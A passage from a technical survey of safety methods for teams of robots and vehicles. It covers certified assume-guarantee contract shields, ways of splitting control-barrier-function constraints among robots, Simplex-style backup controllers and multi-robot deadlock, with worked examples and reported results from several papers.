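This repairs the circular argument because the program has checked both lists together. The certificate settles which cart must brake at four cells, and the other cart's permission to roll on depends on that rather than on its own shield's assumption that the first cart will brake. The proof then goes step by step. The carts start inside the fixed point and every permitted combination keeps them there, so no promise ever fails.

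At four cells, three of the four joint actions are safe, and the certified lists keep two. Contracts are still subject to the limit in the first example, where Adalat and colleagues use a promise that the second agent always chooses 0. The first agent may then choose 1, so the team recovers (1,0), its most rewarding joint action, but loses (0,1). Melcer and colleagues' method for lengthening lists could produce the same result. Adalat and colleagues' newer method adds promises that extend over time and a way to choose among contracts by the team's reward under each.

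The program builds a library of certified contracts before learning starts. During training, a selection rule tries them and favours those with the best recent results. The agents may switch contracts only between episodes, and switching requires a little communication. They need no communication during an episode, as long as each agent can work out its own list of permissions from what it observes.

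### What the contract shields achieved in 2026

Adalat and colleagues tested 15 algorithm variants in six simulated environments. The variants included unprotected learners, learners with penalties or cost limits, ordinary shields and two contract-based methods. They ran each setting three times for a million steps. The table shows the rule in each environment, whether an ordinary local shield could enforce it whatever the other agents did, and the outcome of the search for contracts.

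| Environment | Joint safety rule | Controlled agents | Ordinary local shields | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Every follower keeps a safe gap | 2 | Possible | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland (trains) | No train becomes deadlocked | 2 | Possible | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent attempts a load that needs more help | 2 | Possible | 4,097 | 390 |
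| Connector (routing) | Reserved routes stay clear | 2 | Impossible | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Unloaded robots don't block urgent deliveries | 2 | Impossible | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner keeps a way back until it reaches the goal | 3 | Impossible | 2 | 1 |

Pressure Plate is the clearest example of what a promise can add. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. A holder might step off its plate, so the runner can't guarantee a way back. The substitute local shield therefore keeps the runner out of the doorways, which is safe but prevents it from reaching the goal. Under the certified contract, both holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner may cross.

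In the three environments where ordinary local shields were possible, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with ordinary ones, and came closer to the results of a team with a single central controller and shield. The size of the gain is hard to judge because Adalat and colleagues plot the rewards as curves over three runs and give no table of final values. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time to build the library.

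The safety result rests mainly on a proof by Adalat and colleagues that a team under a certified contract never violates the joint rule. They use the reward curves to measure how much useful behaviour remains. Their simulator is only a weak test of the proof because the program already has the simulator's rules, so nothing in the simulation can depart from the model as a worn brake or a slippery floor would.

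Two or three agents is also a small group. The certification covers the state of the whole environment together with every agent's promise, so the computation it needs should grow with the group much as a central shield's does. Contracts of this kind reduce communication while the agents run, but they don't reduce the advance computation as Brorholt and colleagues did by giving each car a shield over three quantities.

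The search also relies on people to write the statements it combines into promises for each environment, such as that a robot has yielded in the queue or that a holder has not abandoned its plate. For Pressure Plate, the search covered only two contracts. A program can now check a promise, but a person still has to think of the relevant one.

### When the model is wrong or an agent breaks its promise

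The proof requires a finite model that includes every next state that can actually occur. If a braking cart rolls two cells instead of one on a wet track, two carts that brake at a gap of three will collide even though both followed their shields. The agents must also identify the current state correctly. Suppose the real gap is four, but B, the cart that must brake, measures five. B's shield then lets B keep going, and A's shield may let A keep going too, because its design assumes that B will brake.

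Designers often lack such a model. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis note in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that earlier shields needed an approximate finite model and a safety rule in advance, and they propose learning a shield without either. In *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, a summary of his doctoral research, Melcer claims to prevent violations completely where a model is available. Without one, he aims only to maximize safety, and he describes that work as still in progress.

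The proof also holds only if every agent chooses from its own list. If a holder in Pressure Plate breaks down and rolls off its plate, the door may close behind the runner. The runner's shield then has no list, because the program defined the shield only for situations inside the fixed point. Unilateral permission would have avoided this by never letting the runner cross. Contracts allow work that no agent could safely do alone, but they also mean that one agent's failure can endanger another.

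That exchange is easier to accept in a fleet with one owner, who can install all the shields and test them together. The two delivery companies would each need evidence that the other's robots carry the agreed shield and that it works. They would also have to describe their robots' movements as a short list of actions. The cars in Brorholt and colleagues' platoon could only brake, coast or accelerate, whereas a pavement robot can vary its speed and direction continuously.

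## Dividing a shared collision constraint among moving machines

Safety filters, which change a command as little as possible, suit pavement robots because these robots can travel at any speed within a range. When two such robots approach each other, responsibility for avoiding a collision must be divided between them. A poor division can leave one robot with no permitted command even though the two could have passed safely.

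### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

Most of these filters use a control barrier function, or CBF. This is a function *h* of the machines' state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For two robots that must stay a minimum distance apart, *h* can be the current distance minus that minimum. The filter accepts a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α(*h*) is zero when *h* is zero and grows as *h* grows. In the simplest case it is *h* times a constant, called the gain. When the robots are far apart, *h* is large and may shrink quickly. As *h* approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may shrink. Robots that start with *h* at zero or above therefore stay there, as long as the filter finds an acceptable command at every moment.

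Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, write the search for the closest safe command as

minimize ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where *u*ₚ is the command that the planner proposes and *u* is the one that the machine carries out. A real filter also has to respect the limits of the motors and brakes.

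If the command is an acceleration, it doesn't affect d*h*/d*t* immediately, because it has to change the speed first. Designers therefore define a second quantity, ψ = d*h*/d*t* + α₁(*h*), which must also stay at zero or above, and require dψ/d*t* ≥ −α₂(ψ). The acceleration appears in this condition, so the filter can limit it.

Suppose two robots roll towards each other on a line. The gap between them exceeds the minimum separation by 1 metre, and the gain is 1 per second. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds at which they approach, *h* shrinks at *v*₁ + *v*₂, and the condition becomes

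*v*₁ + *v*₂ ≤ 1 metre per second.

A central filter can apply this constraint directly. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) uses one optimization problem for the whole team, in which every robot's command is an unknown and each pair of robots has its own condition. If the planners in the example propose 0.9 and 0.3 metres per second, the closest safe pair of speeds is 0.8 and 0.2.

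### Shares that add up to one

To let each robot run its own filter, the designer first separates the condition into parts. For most models it has the form

*b* + *G*₁*u*₁ + *G*₂*u*₂ ≥ 0,

where *b* collects everything that doesn't depend on the commands, and *G*₁*u*₁ and *G*₂*u*₂ are the contributions of the two robots. In the example *b* is 1, and each contribution is the robot's approach speed with a minus sign. The designer then gives the robots responsibility shares θ₁ and θ₂, which are not negative and add up to 1. Each robot's filter enforces only its own part:

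θ₁*b* + *G*₁*u*₁ ≥ 0 and θ₂*b* + *G*₂*u*₂ ≥ 0.

Adding the two gives back the joint condition, because θ₁*b* + θ₂*b* = *b*. If both robots comply locally, the pair is safe.

With equal shares, each robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. Robot 1's proposed speed therefore drops from 0.9 to 0.5, while robot 2 keeps its proposed 0.3. Robot 1 is slower than it was under the central filter, and robot 2 leaves 0.2 metres per second of its allowance unused.

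When *b* is positive, as here, the shares divide an allowance. If *b* is negative, for instance because two robots are closing so fast that at least one must brake, the shares divide the required correction, and the robot with the larger share has to do more of the braking.

The robots can use any shares, and change them from moment to moment, as long as the two shares in use always add up to 1. If robot 2 changes to a share of 0.8 while robot 1 still uses 0.5, they are allowed to approach each other at 1.3 metres per second. *GJK-CBF* (2026), which applies the same division to robots with convex bodies of any shape, assumes that communication is perfect and that each robot's local problem has a solution.

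Robots do not need to exchange their shares if the shares are fixed. In *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019), the shares are either known to all robots in advance or agreed between neighbours while they move. The two delivery companies could use the first option, without messages between robots, if they agreed on the shares, the minimum distance and the gain, and if their robots measured the gap and each other's motion accurately.

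The usual starting point is to divide the constraint equally. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) attributes equal shares to the barrier certificates that Wang, Ames and Egerstedt published in 2017. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) describes the same certificates as dividing each constraint in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits, which gives equal shares only when the robots have the same limits.

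### When a robot can't keep to its share

Now suppose that robot 2 can't approach more slowly than 0.8 metres per second, perhaps because it is a loaded cart on a ramp. Equal shares limit it to 0.5, so its filter has no valid speed to choose, and the problem is called infeasible. Shares of 0.2 and 0.8 solve it, because robot 1 then approaches at no more than 0.2 and robot 2 at 0.8, which together give the permitted closing speed of 1 metre per second.

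This works only briefly. If the robots use their whole allowance, the remaining distance shrinks from 1 metre to 0.8 metres in less than a quarter of a second, and robot 1 then has to stop. When half a metre remains, the joint limit is 0.5 metres per second, and robot 2 alone exceeds it. The pair can still comply if robot 1 reverses at 0.3 metres per second, but no valid division of the limit permits this, because robot 2 would need a share of 1.6.

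Having several neighbours creates a different difficulty. Suppose three robots are on the line, with half a metre to spare in each gap, and both outer robots move inwards at no less than 0.8 metres per second. The middle robot would have to move right at 0.3 or more to satisfy the condition on its left, and left at 0.3 or more to satisfy the one on its right, so it can't satisfy both. The two gaps together shrink at no less than 1.6 metres per second, while the two conditions together allow only 1. The middle robot's speed doesn't affect that total, so giving it a more powerful motor wouldn't help.

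Cohen and colleagues prove that certain sets of barrier conditions, such as upper and lower bounds on quantities that a machine can control independently, always have a common solution. Their result doesn't include limits on the commands, which cause the trouble in both examples here.

Many filters have a fallback rule for when no solution exists. The robots in the 2019 work on uncertainty slow to a stop, which can cause deadlock. An ordinary solver only reports that it has failed, so the designer doesn't learn which neighbour caused the failure or whether dividing the constraint differently would have prevented it.

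### Finding the conflict and optimizing the shares

Sah and Keshavan replace that yes-or-no report with a number, the feasibility reserve, which compares what the conditions require with what the robots' actuators (motors and brakes) can supply. With one condition, the reserve is the sum of *b* and each robot's best contribution. For the two robots a metre apart, if robot 1 can stop but not reverse, the reserve is 1 − 0 − 0.8 = 0.2. A positive reserve means a joint solution exists.

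With several conditions, the calculation gives each condition *k* a weight λₖ. The weights are not negative and add up to 1. The reserve is the lowest value that any choice of weights produces:

*M* = min over λ of [ Σₖ λₖ*b*ₖ + Σᵢ max over *u*ᵢ of Σₖ λₖ*G*ₖᵢ*u*ᵢ ].

The first sum is the demand and the second is the supply. A joint command exists exactly when *M* is zero or more. For the three robots on the line, weighting both conditions equally gives the lowest value. The middle robot's contribution is then zero, and the reserve is −0.3.

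The weights that produce the minimum also identify the conditions in conflict, since conditions with zero weight play no part. The calculation also gives the benefit of strengthening each robot's actuators. Sah and Keshavan prove that in the standard construction, changing the gains alters the demand but can't increase the supply. Doubling the gain would make the three-robot problem temporarily solvable, because the conditions would permit a total of 2 metres per second. The conflict would return an eighth of a second later, with the gaps closing at 1.6 metres per second.

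They choose the shares with a second calculation. A robot's local margin is the amount by which it can satisfy its tightest condition. The program looks for the shares that make the smallest local margin in the team as large as possible:

maximize *t* subject to *t* ≤ θₖᵢ*b*ₖ + *G*ₖᵢ*u*ᵢ for every condition *k* and every robot *i* in it,

with the shares of each condition adding up to 1 and every command within its robot's limits. If those limits form a shape with flat sides, this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. For the two robots a metre apart, with robot 1 able to stop but not reverse, it gives shares of 0.1 and 0.9. Each robot then has 0.1 metres per second to spare. The program leaves more slack for robot 2 than the 0.2 and 0.8 split does, but it also slows robot 1, because it maximizes the margin and not progress towards the goals.

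If *t* is zero or more, the program sends out the shares and each robot picks its own closest permitted command. If *t* is negative, no shares work, and the robots apply the commands that the program found while computing *t*, which are not always the best available. With half a metre left in the two-robot example, robot 2 alone determines the worst margin, which is −0.3. The program then rates all speeds for robot 1 up to 0.3 forwards equally, although only reversing at 0.3 or faster is safe. A central filter would find the safe command.

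Sah and Keshavan tested the shares on simulated vehicles that can accelerate only in the direction they face. Between 6 and 12 vehicles crossed a square 5.2 metres wide to random goals. In the mixed fleets, the strongest vehicle had up to four times the acceleration of the weakest. Each method ran on the same 160 tasks for each type of fleet. One method, taken from *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026), sets the shares by a rule based on each robot's capabilities. The table gives the percentage of control steps at which the filters had no solution.

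| Division | Mixed fleets, 6 robots | Mixed fleets, 12 robots | Mixed fleets, all sizes | Identical robots, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 28.9% | 68.4% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Weighted by capability | 23.9% | 68.0% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Optimized shares | 6.3% | 7.8% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Central filter, no division | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 6.8% |

For identical robots, the optimized shares did slightly better than the central filter. The robots must have reached different states under the two methods, because the shares can't have an advantage in any single state. Whenever the local problems have solutions, the joint problem has one too.

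In the mixed fleets, vehicles broke the safety distance in 118 of 160 runs with equal shares, and still did in 24 of 160 (15%) with optimized shares. The square was very crowded for vehicles 60 centimetres across, so a roomier warehouse would probably see fewer failures and a smaller difference between the methods.

In a separate test of 52 conflicts among 6 to 16 robots, relaxing the condition for the pair that the diagnosis identified made the problem solvable in 94% of cases. Relaxing the condition for the closest pair, or for the pair with the lowest *h*, worked in only 4% to 6%. In the three cases where relaxing the identified pair's condition failed, a second conflict remained. The diagnosis therefore finds a real cause of the conflict, though possibly not the only one. In operation, relaxing a pair's condition would let that pair come closer than the rule allows.

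Although each robot runs its own filter, the linear program needs the joint state of all of them at every step. Some component has to collect this information and send back the shares, so much of the dependence on a central computer remains. The reserve at one moment also doesn't guarantee that a solution will exist at the next. Sah and Keshavan haven't tested the method on hardware.

### Giving the whole constraint to one robot

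Another approach makes one robot in each pair responsible for the entire condition and releases the other, so a robot with many neighbours has fewer conditions to satisfy. For example, three robots that are all close to one another have three conditions, one for each pair. If robot 1 handles the condition it shares with robot 2, robot 2 handles the one with robot 3, and robot 3 handles the one with robot 1, each robot enforces one condition instead of two.

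Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, assign the conditions by auction. Each robot calculates how far it would have to change its planned acceleration to satisfy one condition alone, and bids the square of that change. If the change exceeds the robot's limits, the bid is infinite. Nearby robots exchange bids and the lower bidder takes the condition, up to a maximum number per robot. If neither can manage it, both enforce the condition until one can.

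This needs only local messages, but each bid accounts for only one condition. A robot could win two auctions and be unable to satisfy both conditions, like the middle robot on the line. Autenrieb and Spiller show simulations with 3, 8 and 20 robots that keep their distance, but report no failure rates.

*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a central layer to assign responsibility. The layer solves a mixed-integer program, an optimization in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, here 1 for responsible and 0 for released. The program minimizes the total estimated correction while covering every pair. In a simulation with 100 robots, the last robot reached its goal after 7.50 seconds, compared with 22.60 seconds when every robot enforced all its own conditions.

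The mixed-integer program may contribute little to this improvement. In its simplified form, nothing links one pair to another, so the optimal solution chooses the robot with the lower cost in each pair. The auction does the same when no robot reaches its maximum. The improvement more likely comes from having one robot react to each encounter instead of two. The simulation ignored limits on acceleration, and the safety proof assumes that every local filter has a solution. The comparison therefore can't show whether the assignment prevents the failures that Sah and Keshavan measured.

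Releasing one robot from the constraint carries a risk that dividing it into shares avoids. A released robot has no local condition for that pair, whereas even a robot with a share of zero has one (in the line example, it may not approach at all). The responsible robot must estimate what the released robot will do, and the 2026 proof holds only if the released robot doesn't accelerate towards it more than estimated. Suppose robot 1 takes responsibility, estimates that robot 2 will continue at 0.8 metres per second, and so limits itself to 0.2. If robot 2 then speeds up to 1.2, they close at 1.4. Both papers also mention the assumption that a neighbour will mirror the robot's own avoidance. If the responsible robot relies on this and makes only half of the correction, a released neighbour may not make the other half.

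### Filters that still have a solution at the next step

A barrier condition can permit a speed from which the vehicle can't stop in time. With a gain of 1 per second, for example, the condition lets a car approach a stationary one at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second, when the margin is 13.9 metres. But a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 16.1 metres to stop from that speed, so by then no command can prevent the collision. Dividing the responsibility differently would not have helped.

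Xu and colleagues avoid this by applying the condition to a prediction of what would happen if all vehicles braked as hard as they could along their routes until they stopped. At each step, the filter computes this prediction, finds the smallest margin anywhere in it, and limits how much that margin may shrink in one step. As long as the margin isn't negative, full braking satisfies every condition, so the filter always has at least one solution, a property called recursive feasibility.

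Dividing such a condition takes more care, because a computer checks it at intervals. The effects of two vehicles' movements add up over an infinitely short time, but they can interact over a finite step. For example, two carts are side by side, 1 metre apart. Each plans to roll 1 metre forwards while drifting 30 centimetres towards the other, and checks its plan against the other's current position. If only one cart moved, they would end up 1.22 metres apart, but if both move, they end up 40 centimetres apart.

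Xu and colleagues therefore fix in advance the direction that separates the two vehicles in the braking prediction. Each vehicle may use only its share of the available room along that direction. For the carts, the direction runs straight across the gap, and each cart would count its 30 centimetres of drift in full. A vehicle that is approaching the other gets a larger share. The shares affect only how freely each vehicle can move, because full braking satisfies both parts of the constraint however the room is split.

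They tested this on ten learned driving programs deliberately left unsafe. In 60 one-minute simulations of a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12, the unfiltered vehicles had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. Five filters that checked only one step ahead reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22, and every remaining collision followed a step at which the filter had no solution. There were no collisions with any of the six filters that used a braking prediction. A version with a half-and-half split lost its guarantee in 4 of the 60 runs, although no crash followed, while the version with a fixed direction never lost it.

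A central version was equally safe and let the same number of vehicles through, but took 80.6 milliseconds per step compared with 12.6. With 20 or more vehicles, it could not finish a step within the 100-millisecond control cycle.

In a replay of recorded roundabout traffic, 1,264 simulated vehicles replaced human drivers over 115 kilometres without a collision. Their median travel time was 14% shorter, mostly because the filter doesn't include right of way and they entered gaps that people would have left open. Their motion was also much jerkier. The recordings contained no pedestrians or cyclists. The method assumes that every vehicle cooperates and broadcasts its state and route over links without delays or losses. Xu and colleagues haven't yet tried it on real vehicles.

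### Training agents to do without the filter

The computation for a central filter also grows quickly with the number of machines, because every pair adds a condition. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses a central filter only during training. The aim is to train each agent to act as the filter would, so that it can later run without the filter, using only what it senses nearby.

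When Gadipudi and colleagues trained three agents with a standard learning method and then removed the filter, 98.3% of episodes ended in a collision. The filter had corrected every dangerous proposal, so the agents never experienced the consequences and did not learn to stop making them. They had also seen hardly any near-collisions. To prevent this, the researchers train the agents on the corrected actions. They also generate artificial near-collision states, use the filter to compute the right command for each, and train the agents to copy it.

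For robots that command their speed directly, small errors provably don't build up. If an agent exceeds the permitted rate of shrinkage by at most ν, *h* never falls below −ν divided by the gain. With a gain of 1 per second, an excess of 5 centimetres per second can use up at most 5 centimetres of extra margin. When robots sense only their surroundings, the proof again uses equal shares, and two robots don't collide if each keeps its violation of its own half small enough. For robots that command acceleration, the corresponding bound was too loose to be useful at their control rate, so the evidence for them comes from tests.

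The agents with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, 1,200 with three agents and 600 with one. The three-agent result is still compatible with a true rate of about one collision in 400 episodes. Agents trained in threes also had no collisions in teams of up to eight. In teams of twenty, 3.3% of episodes with random starting points and goals had a collision. Each agent took 0.6 milliseconds per decision at every team size, whereas a central filter for twenty agents took 16.9 milliseconds. In tests with up to five small real drones at a time, 17 of 18 flights ended with every drone at its goal and no contact. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and a ground computer ran the agents.

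An agent trained this way no longer has a safety gate. If it meets a situation its training didn't cover, nothing checks its command before the motors receive it. Xu and colleagues trained their vehicles with the filter so that they would need fewer corrections, and then kept the filter. When the vehicles drove without the filter, they had 0.04 collisions per kilometre after this training, compared with 0.89 before. When the filter was on, it had to change 6.1% of their actions instead of 13.7%.

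## What happens after a refusal: backup manoeuvres, stops and deadlock

When a filter finds no acceptable command, or a shield has no permitted action left, another controller has to take over at once because the machine is still moving. In a group, one agent's fallback can endanger another agent. Even fallbacks that are safe together can leave every agent stopped before it reaches its goal.

### A main controller, a backup and a switch

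In the Simplex architecture, an unverified main controller runs the machine until a switch hands control to a fallback controller. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the fallback the baseline controller and the switch the decision module. Designers verify both in advance. The decision module checks the machine's state at regular intervals and switches to the baseline controller if the machine could leave the safe set before the next check.

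The interval between checks adds to the stopping distance. If the module checks ten times a second, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres between checks. If the car needs 25 metres to stop, the module must switch to braking while the wall is still 27 metres away, or slightly further if the car might speed up before the next check.

### Two safe stops that end in a collision

A safety proof that considers only a car and a wall does not cover the vehicle behind the car. Suppose two delivery vehicles drive in line at 10 metres per second. The leader can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower at only 5. The follower starts braking half a second after the leader.

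The leader needs 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres to stop. The follower rolls 5 metres before it brakes and then needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, which makes 15. To stop without touching, they need a gap of at least 15 − 6.25 = 8.75 metres. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking rates *a*₁ for the leader and *a*₂ for the follower, the general condition is

gap ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*₂) − *v*²/(2*a*₁).

If the follower's designers assume that the leader has the same brakes as their own vehicle, the last two terms cancel and a gap of 5 metres looks like enough. If the follower keeps a 6-metre gap and a box falls in front of the leader, the leader's gate correctly orders full braking and the follower hits the leader at about 5 metres per second, even though each vehicle's fallback would have worked on an empty road.

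The formula compares only where the vehicles stop, which is not enough when the follower has the better brakes. If the two braking rates are swapped, the formula gives a minimum gap of 1.25 metres. But the leader is already slowing during the half-second delay, and the gap shrinks by up to 1.67 metres before the follower's stronger brakes take effect. Vehicles 1.5 metres apart would touch while both were still moving, even though their calculated stopping points are 25 centimetres apart. A gate therefore has to check the whole manoeuvre, as Xu and colleagues did when their filter predicted all vehicles braking together.

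### One stored plan for the whole group

A designer can instead treat the group's fallback as a single joint plan and check it during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) set this out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, where CPS stands for cyber-physical systems. Ordinary Simplex needs a verified baseline controller, which is hard to build for machines with complicated dynamics. Their version works even if the baseline controller is sometimes wrong. At each step:

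1. The main controller proposes the next command for every agent.
2. The backup planner writes a candidate plan, which starts with that command and continues with manoeuvres meant to bring the group to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the candidate plan. It accepts the plan only if the group never breaks a rule, including when the last command repeats forever. Such a plan is permanently safe.
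4. If the plan passes, it replaces the one in storage. If it fails, or the check runs out of time, the module keeps the plan that it stored earlier.
5. The agents carry out the first command of the stored plan. The module then deletes that command, unless it is the only one left.

The main controller keeps control as long as the plans pass, because each candidate plan begins with that controller's command. When a candidate fails, the agents follow the last plan that passed until a new one passes.

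The safety proof is by induction. The module starts with a permanently safe plan, which for robots at rest is to stay put. If the module holds a permanently safe plan at some step, the rest of that plan is still permanently safe after the agents carry out its first command. The module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so it also holds one at the next step, and therefore at every later step. The proof does not depend on how good the two controllers are.

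The safety guarantee depends on the check being correct, on a model that covers every disturbance, and on all agents carrying out the plan. It would hold even for a module that rejected every new plan, in which case the robots would never leave. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller always keeps control if each of its commands leaves at least one permanently safe plan, the backup planner always finds one, and the module accepts it.

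For the two delivery vehicles, the joint plan could make the leader brake at only 5 metres per second squared whenever it has 10 metres clear ahead. If they started 6 metres apart, they would stop 1 metre apart, even with the half-second delay. Neither vehicle's own fallback would include this gentler stop, because only the follower benefits from it.

### Robots on a circle and simulated F-16s

Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues extended the method in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*. In their first simulation, robots start evenly spaced around a circle of radius 10 units and must cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The backup planner steers them out of the circle. With seven robots, the planner produced an unsafe plan at the eleventh step, and the stored plan from the previous step kept them apart. With twelve robots,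 the module rejected ten plans in one run, but all the robots arrived and stayed at least 1.724 units apart.

Here the module accepts a plan if the robots keep their distance throughout and their straight-line paths afterwards don't cross. As described, this check could accept an unsafe plan. Two robots moving in opposite directions on parallel lines half a unit apart would pass much closer than 1.7 units, even though their paths never cross. The backup planner makes this unlikely by sending the robots outwards, but the proof holds only if the check rejects every unsafe plan.

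The second simulation used F-16 aircraft, each with 16 state variables. The backup was a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, that used neural networks to compress a large look-up table. Sheikhi and colleagues adapted it for groups by running it for each aircraft against every other. In a test with three aircraft, the backup alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the joint check set to 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft crossed in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. Four aircraft were safe under both methods, but flew much straighter with the joint check.

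A margin of half a foot is enough only if the model is exact. Computing time could also be a problem on real aircraft. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers chose a new command every two seconds. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight in that interval, but each plan has to be simulated until the aircraft are flying apart. Late checks would keep the group on the old plan, without making it unsafe.

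### Letting some agents carry on

In the basic method, one risky pair makes the whole group switch to the stored plan. Sheikhi and colleagues address this by blending commands. If the new plan fails its check, the module puts one agent back on its part of the stored plan and checks the mixture, because that agent's stored manoeuvre may cross another's new one. If the mixture fails too, the module puts a second agent back and checks again, and so on. In the worst case, every agent ends up on the stored plan, which is already known to be safe.

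The table gives the average percentage of robots that had reached their targets, or come very close, after 200 steps.

| Robots | All switch together | Blended commands |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41.7% | 100% |
| 12 | 8.3% | 99.2% |
| 13 | 0% | 93.9% |
| 14 | 0% | 87.5% |
| 15 | 0% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 0% | 59.1% |

Sheikhi and colleagues report repeating each experiment 20 times. But the averages and spreads without blending exactly match 5 complete successes in 12 runs for 11 robots and 1 in 12 for 12 robots, so those results may come from fewer runs. The difference between the results with and without blending is too large for this to change the conclusion, and the twelve-robot run in which every robot arrived was an exception for the basic method.

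Without blending, the crowded robots kept moving in a cycle, as the backup drove them all outwards and the main controller brought them back in. Blending breaks this cycle by letting some robots get past while others retreat. However, blending requires more checks and doesn't suit jobs that all the agents must either finish together or abandon together.

### Backups that switch together

Phan and colleagues coordinate fallbacks without simulating a joint plan at every step. Their example is a single rover, but its mission planner and navigation software each have a Simplex switch. When the battery runs low, the mission planner's baseline controller sends the rover back to the last power station it passed. This is safe only if the rover can get there on the remaining charge. The ordinary navigation controller does not guarantee that, but the baseline navigation controller does, because it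 retraces the outward path. The mission planner therefore forces navigation to switch whenever it switches itself.

The two components have an assume-guarantee contract like those between the cars in Brorholt and colleagues' platoon, and the contract determines when the rover turns back. It does so once its charge is no more than the most it could use before the next check plus the charge needed to drive back over that stretch, turn round and retrace the path so far. In one simulated trip, the rover turned back with 29.07 of its 100 units of charge and reached the station with 0.07 left. Phan and colleagues assumed no errors in movement or position, so a real rover would need more in reserve.

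The same idea would help the two delivery vehicles. The leader could signal the follower whenever its fallback starts, which would shorten the half-second delay, although the follower would still need room to stop with its weaker brakes. Contracts need much less computing during operation than joint plans do, but designers have to verify every baseline controller in advance and work out by hand which switches must happen together.

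### Safe, but stuck

A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every robot reaching its goal. A collision happens at a definite moment, but a robot that hasn't arrived might still arrive. Phan and colleagues therefore say that Simplex, whose decision module looks only one interval ahead, is not intended for liveness in general. But Simplex can enforce a deadline. If the rover must visit all its targets by a set time, the module can check whether the baseline controllers could still finish in time from anywhere the rover might be at the next check.

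Agents in a deadlock wait for one another indefinitely. Agents in a livelock keep moving or reacting without making progress, like the crowded robots on the circle. A timer that triggers when robots stay still would detect a deadlock but miss a livelock.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, proved that barrier-function filters can cause deadlock. Take two robots that meet head-on in a corridor, each with its goal beyond the other. Their filters split the collision constraint equally. If *D* is the distance between the robots, *D*ₛ the minimum distance and γ the gain, each robot may approach at a speed of at most

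γ(*D*² − *D*ₛ²)/(4*D*).

With a minimum separation of 1 metre and a gain of 2 per second, the speed limit is 0.75 metres per second when the robots are 2 metres apart, about 0.1 at 1.1 metres, and zero at 1 metre. At that distance, if a robot's controller still outputs a velocity of 1.5 metres per second towards the goal, the filter adds 1.5 metres per second in the opposite direction, and the robot stands still at the edge of the safe set.

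Making one robot drive more aggressively toward its goal doesn't prevent deadlock. It reaches its speed limit earlier than the other, but both still stop. An open room doesn't prevent deadlock either if the robots and their goals are all on one line, because neither the proposed command nor the filter's correction has a sideways component.

Such exact alignment is rare for two robots in open space. In Grover and colleagues' experiment with two real wheeled robots, sensor noise kept the robots from staying aligned, so the researchers had to start from an artificial deadlock. With three real robots, deadlock occurred on its own. The number of possible deadlock arrangements also grows quickly, by their count from one for two robots to four for three and 18 for four. In a narrow corridor, the walls hold the robots in line, so noise is unlikely to free them.

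Automated cars can get stuck as well. *STCLocker* (2025) presents a tool that searches for simulated traffic scenarios in which several automated vehicles block one another. It reported 65.4 deadlocks, of which people confirmed 46.4 (the fractions are presumably averages over repeated searches). In one case, two approaching cars stopped and each kept waiting for the other. The tool also reported deadlocks among vehicles that could communicate and cooperate, and people confirmed 48.2 of these.

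### Ways out of a deadlock

The simplest remedy is perturbation, a small random push. Grover and colleagues object that the filters can then lead the robots back into the same deadlock. The push can also break the safety rule, since the robots are already at the minimum distance. Filtering the push would prevent this but might also cancel most of it.

Grover and colleagues use a shared turning rule instead. When the robots have almost stopped but are still far from their goals, they rotate around each other at the minimum distance until they have swapped places, then drive on to their goals. The researchers prove that two robots following this rule reach their goals without deadlocking again, and demonstrate the rule with two and three robots, in simulation and on real machines. They don't report how often it succeeds over many trials. The manoeuvre needs space. Two robots 60 centimetres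 wide whose centres stay 1 metre apart sweep out a circle 1.6 metres across. The proof leaves out walls and other traffic, so a turning robot could hit a third one.

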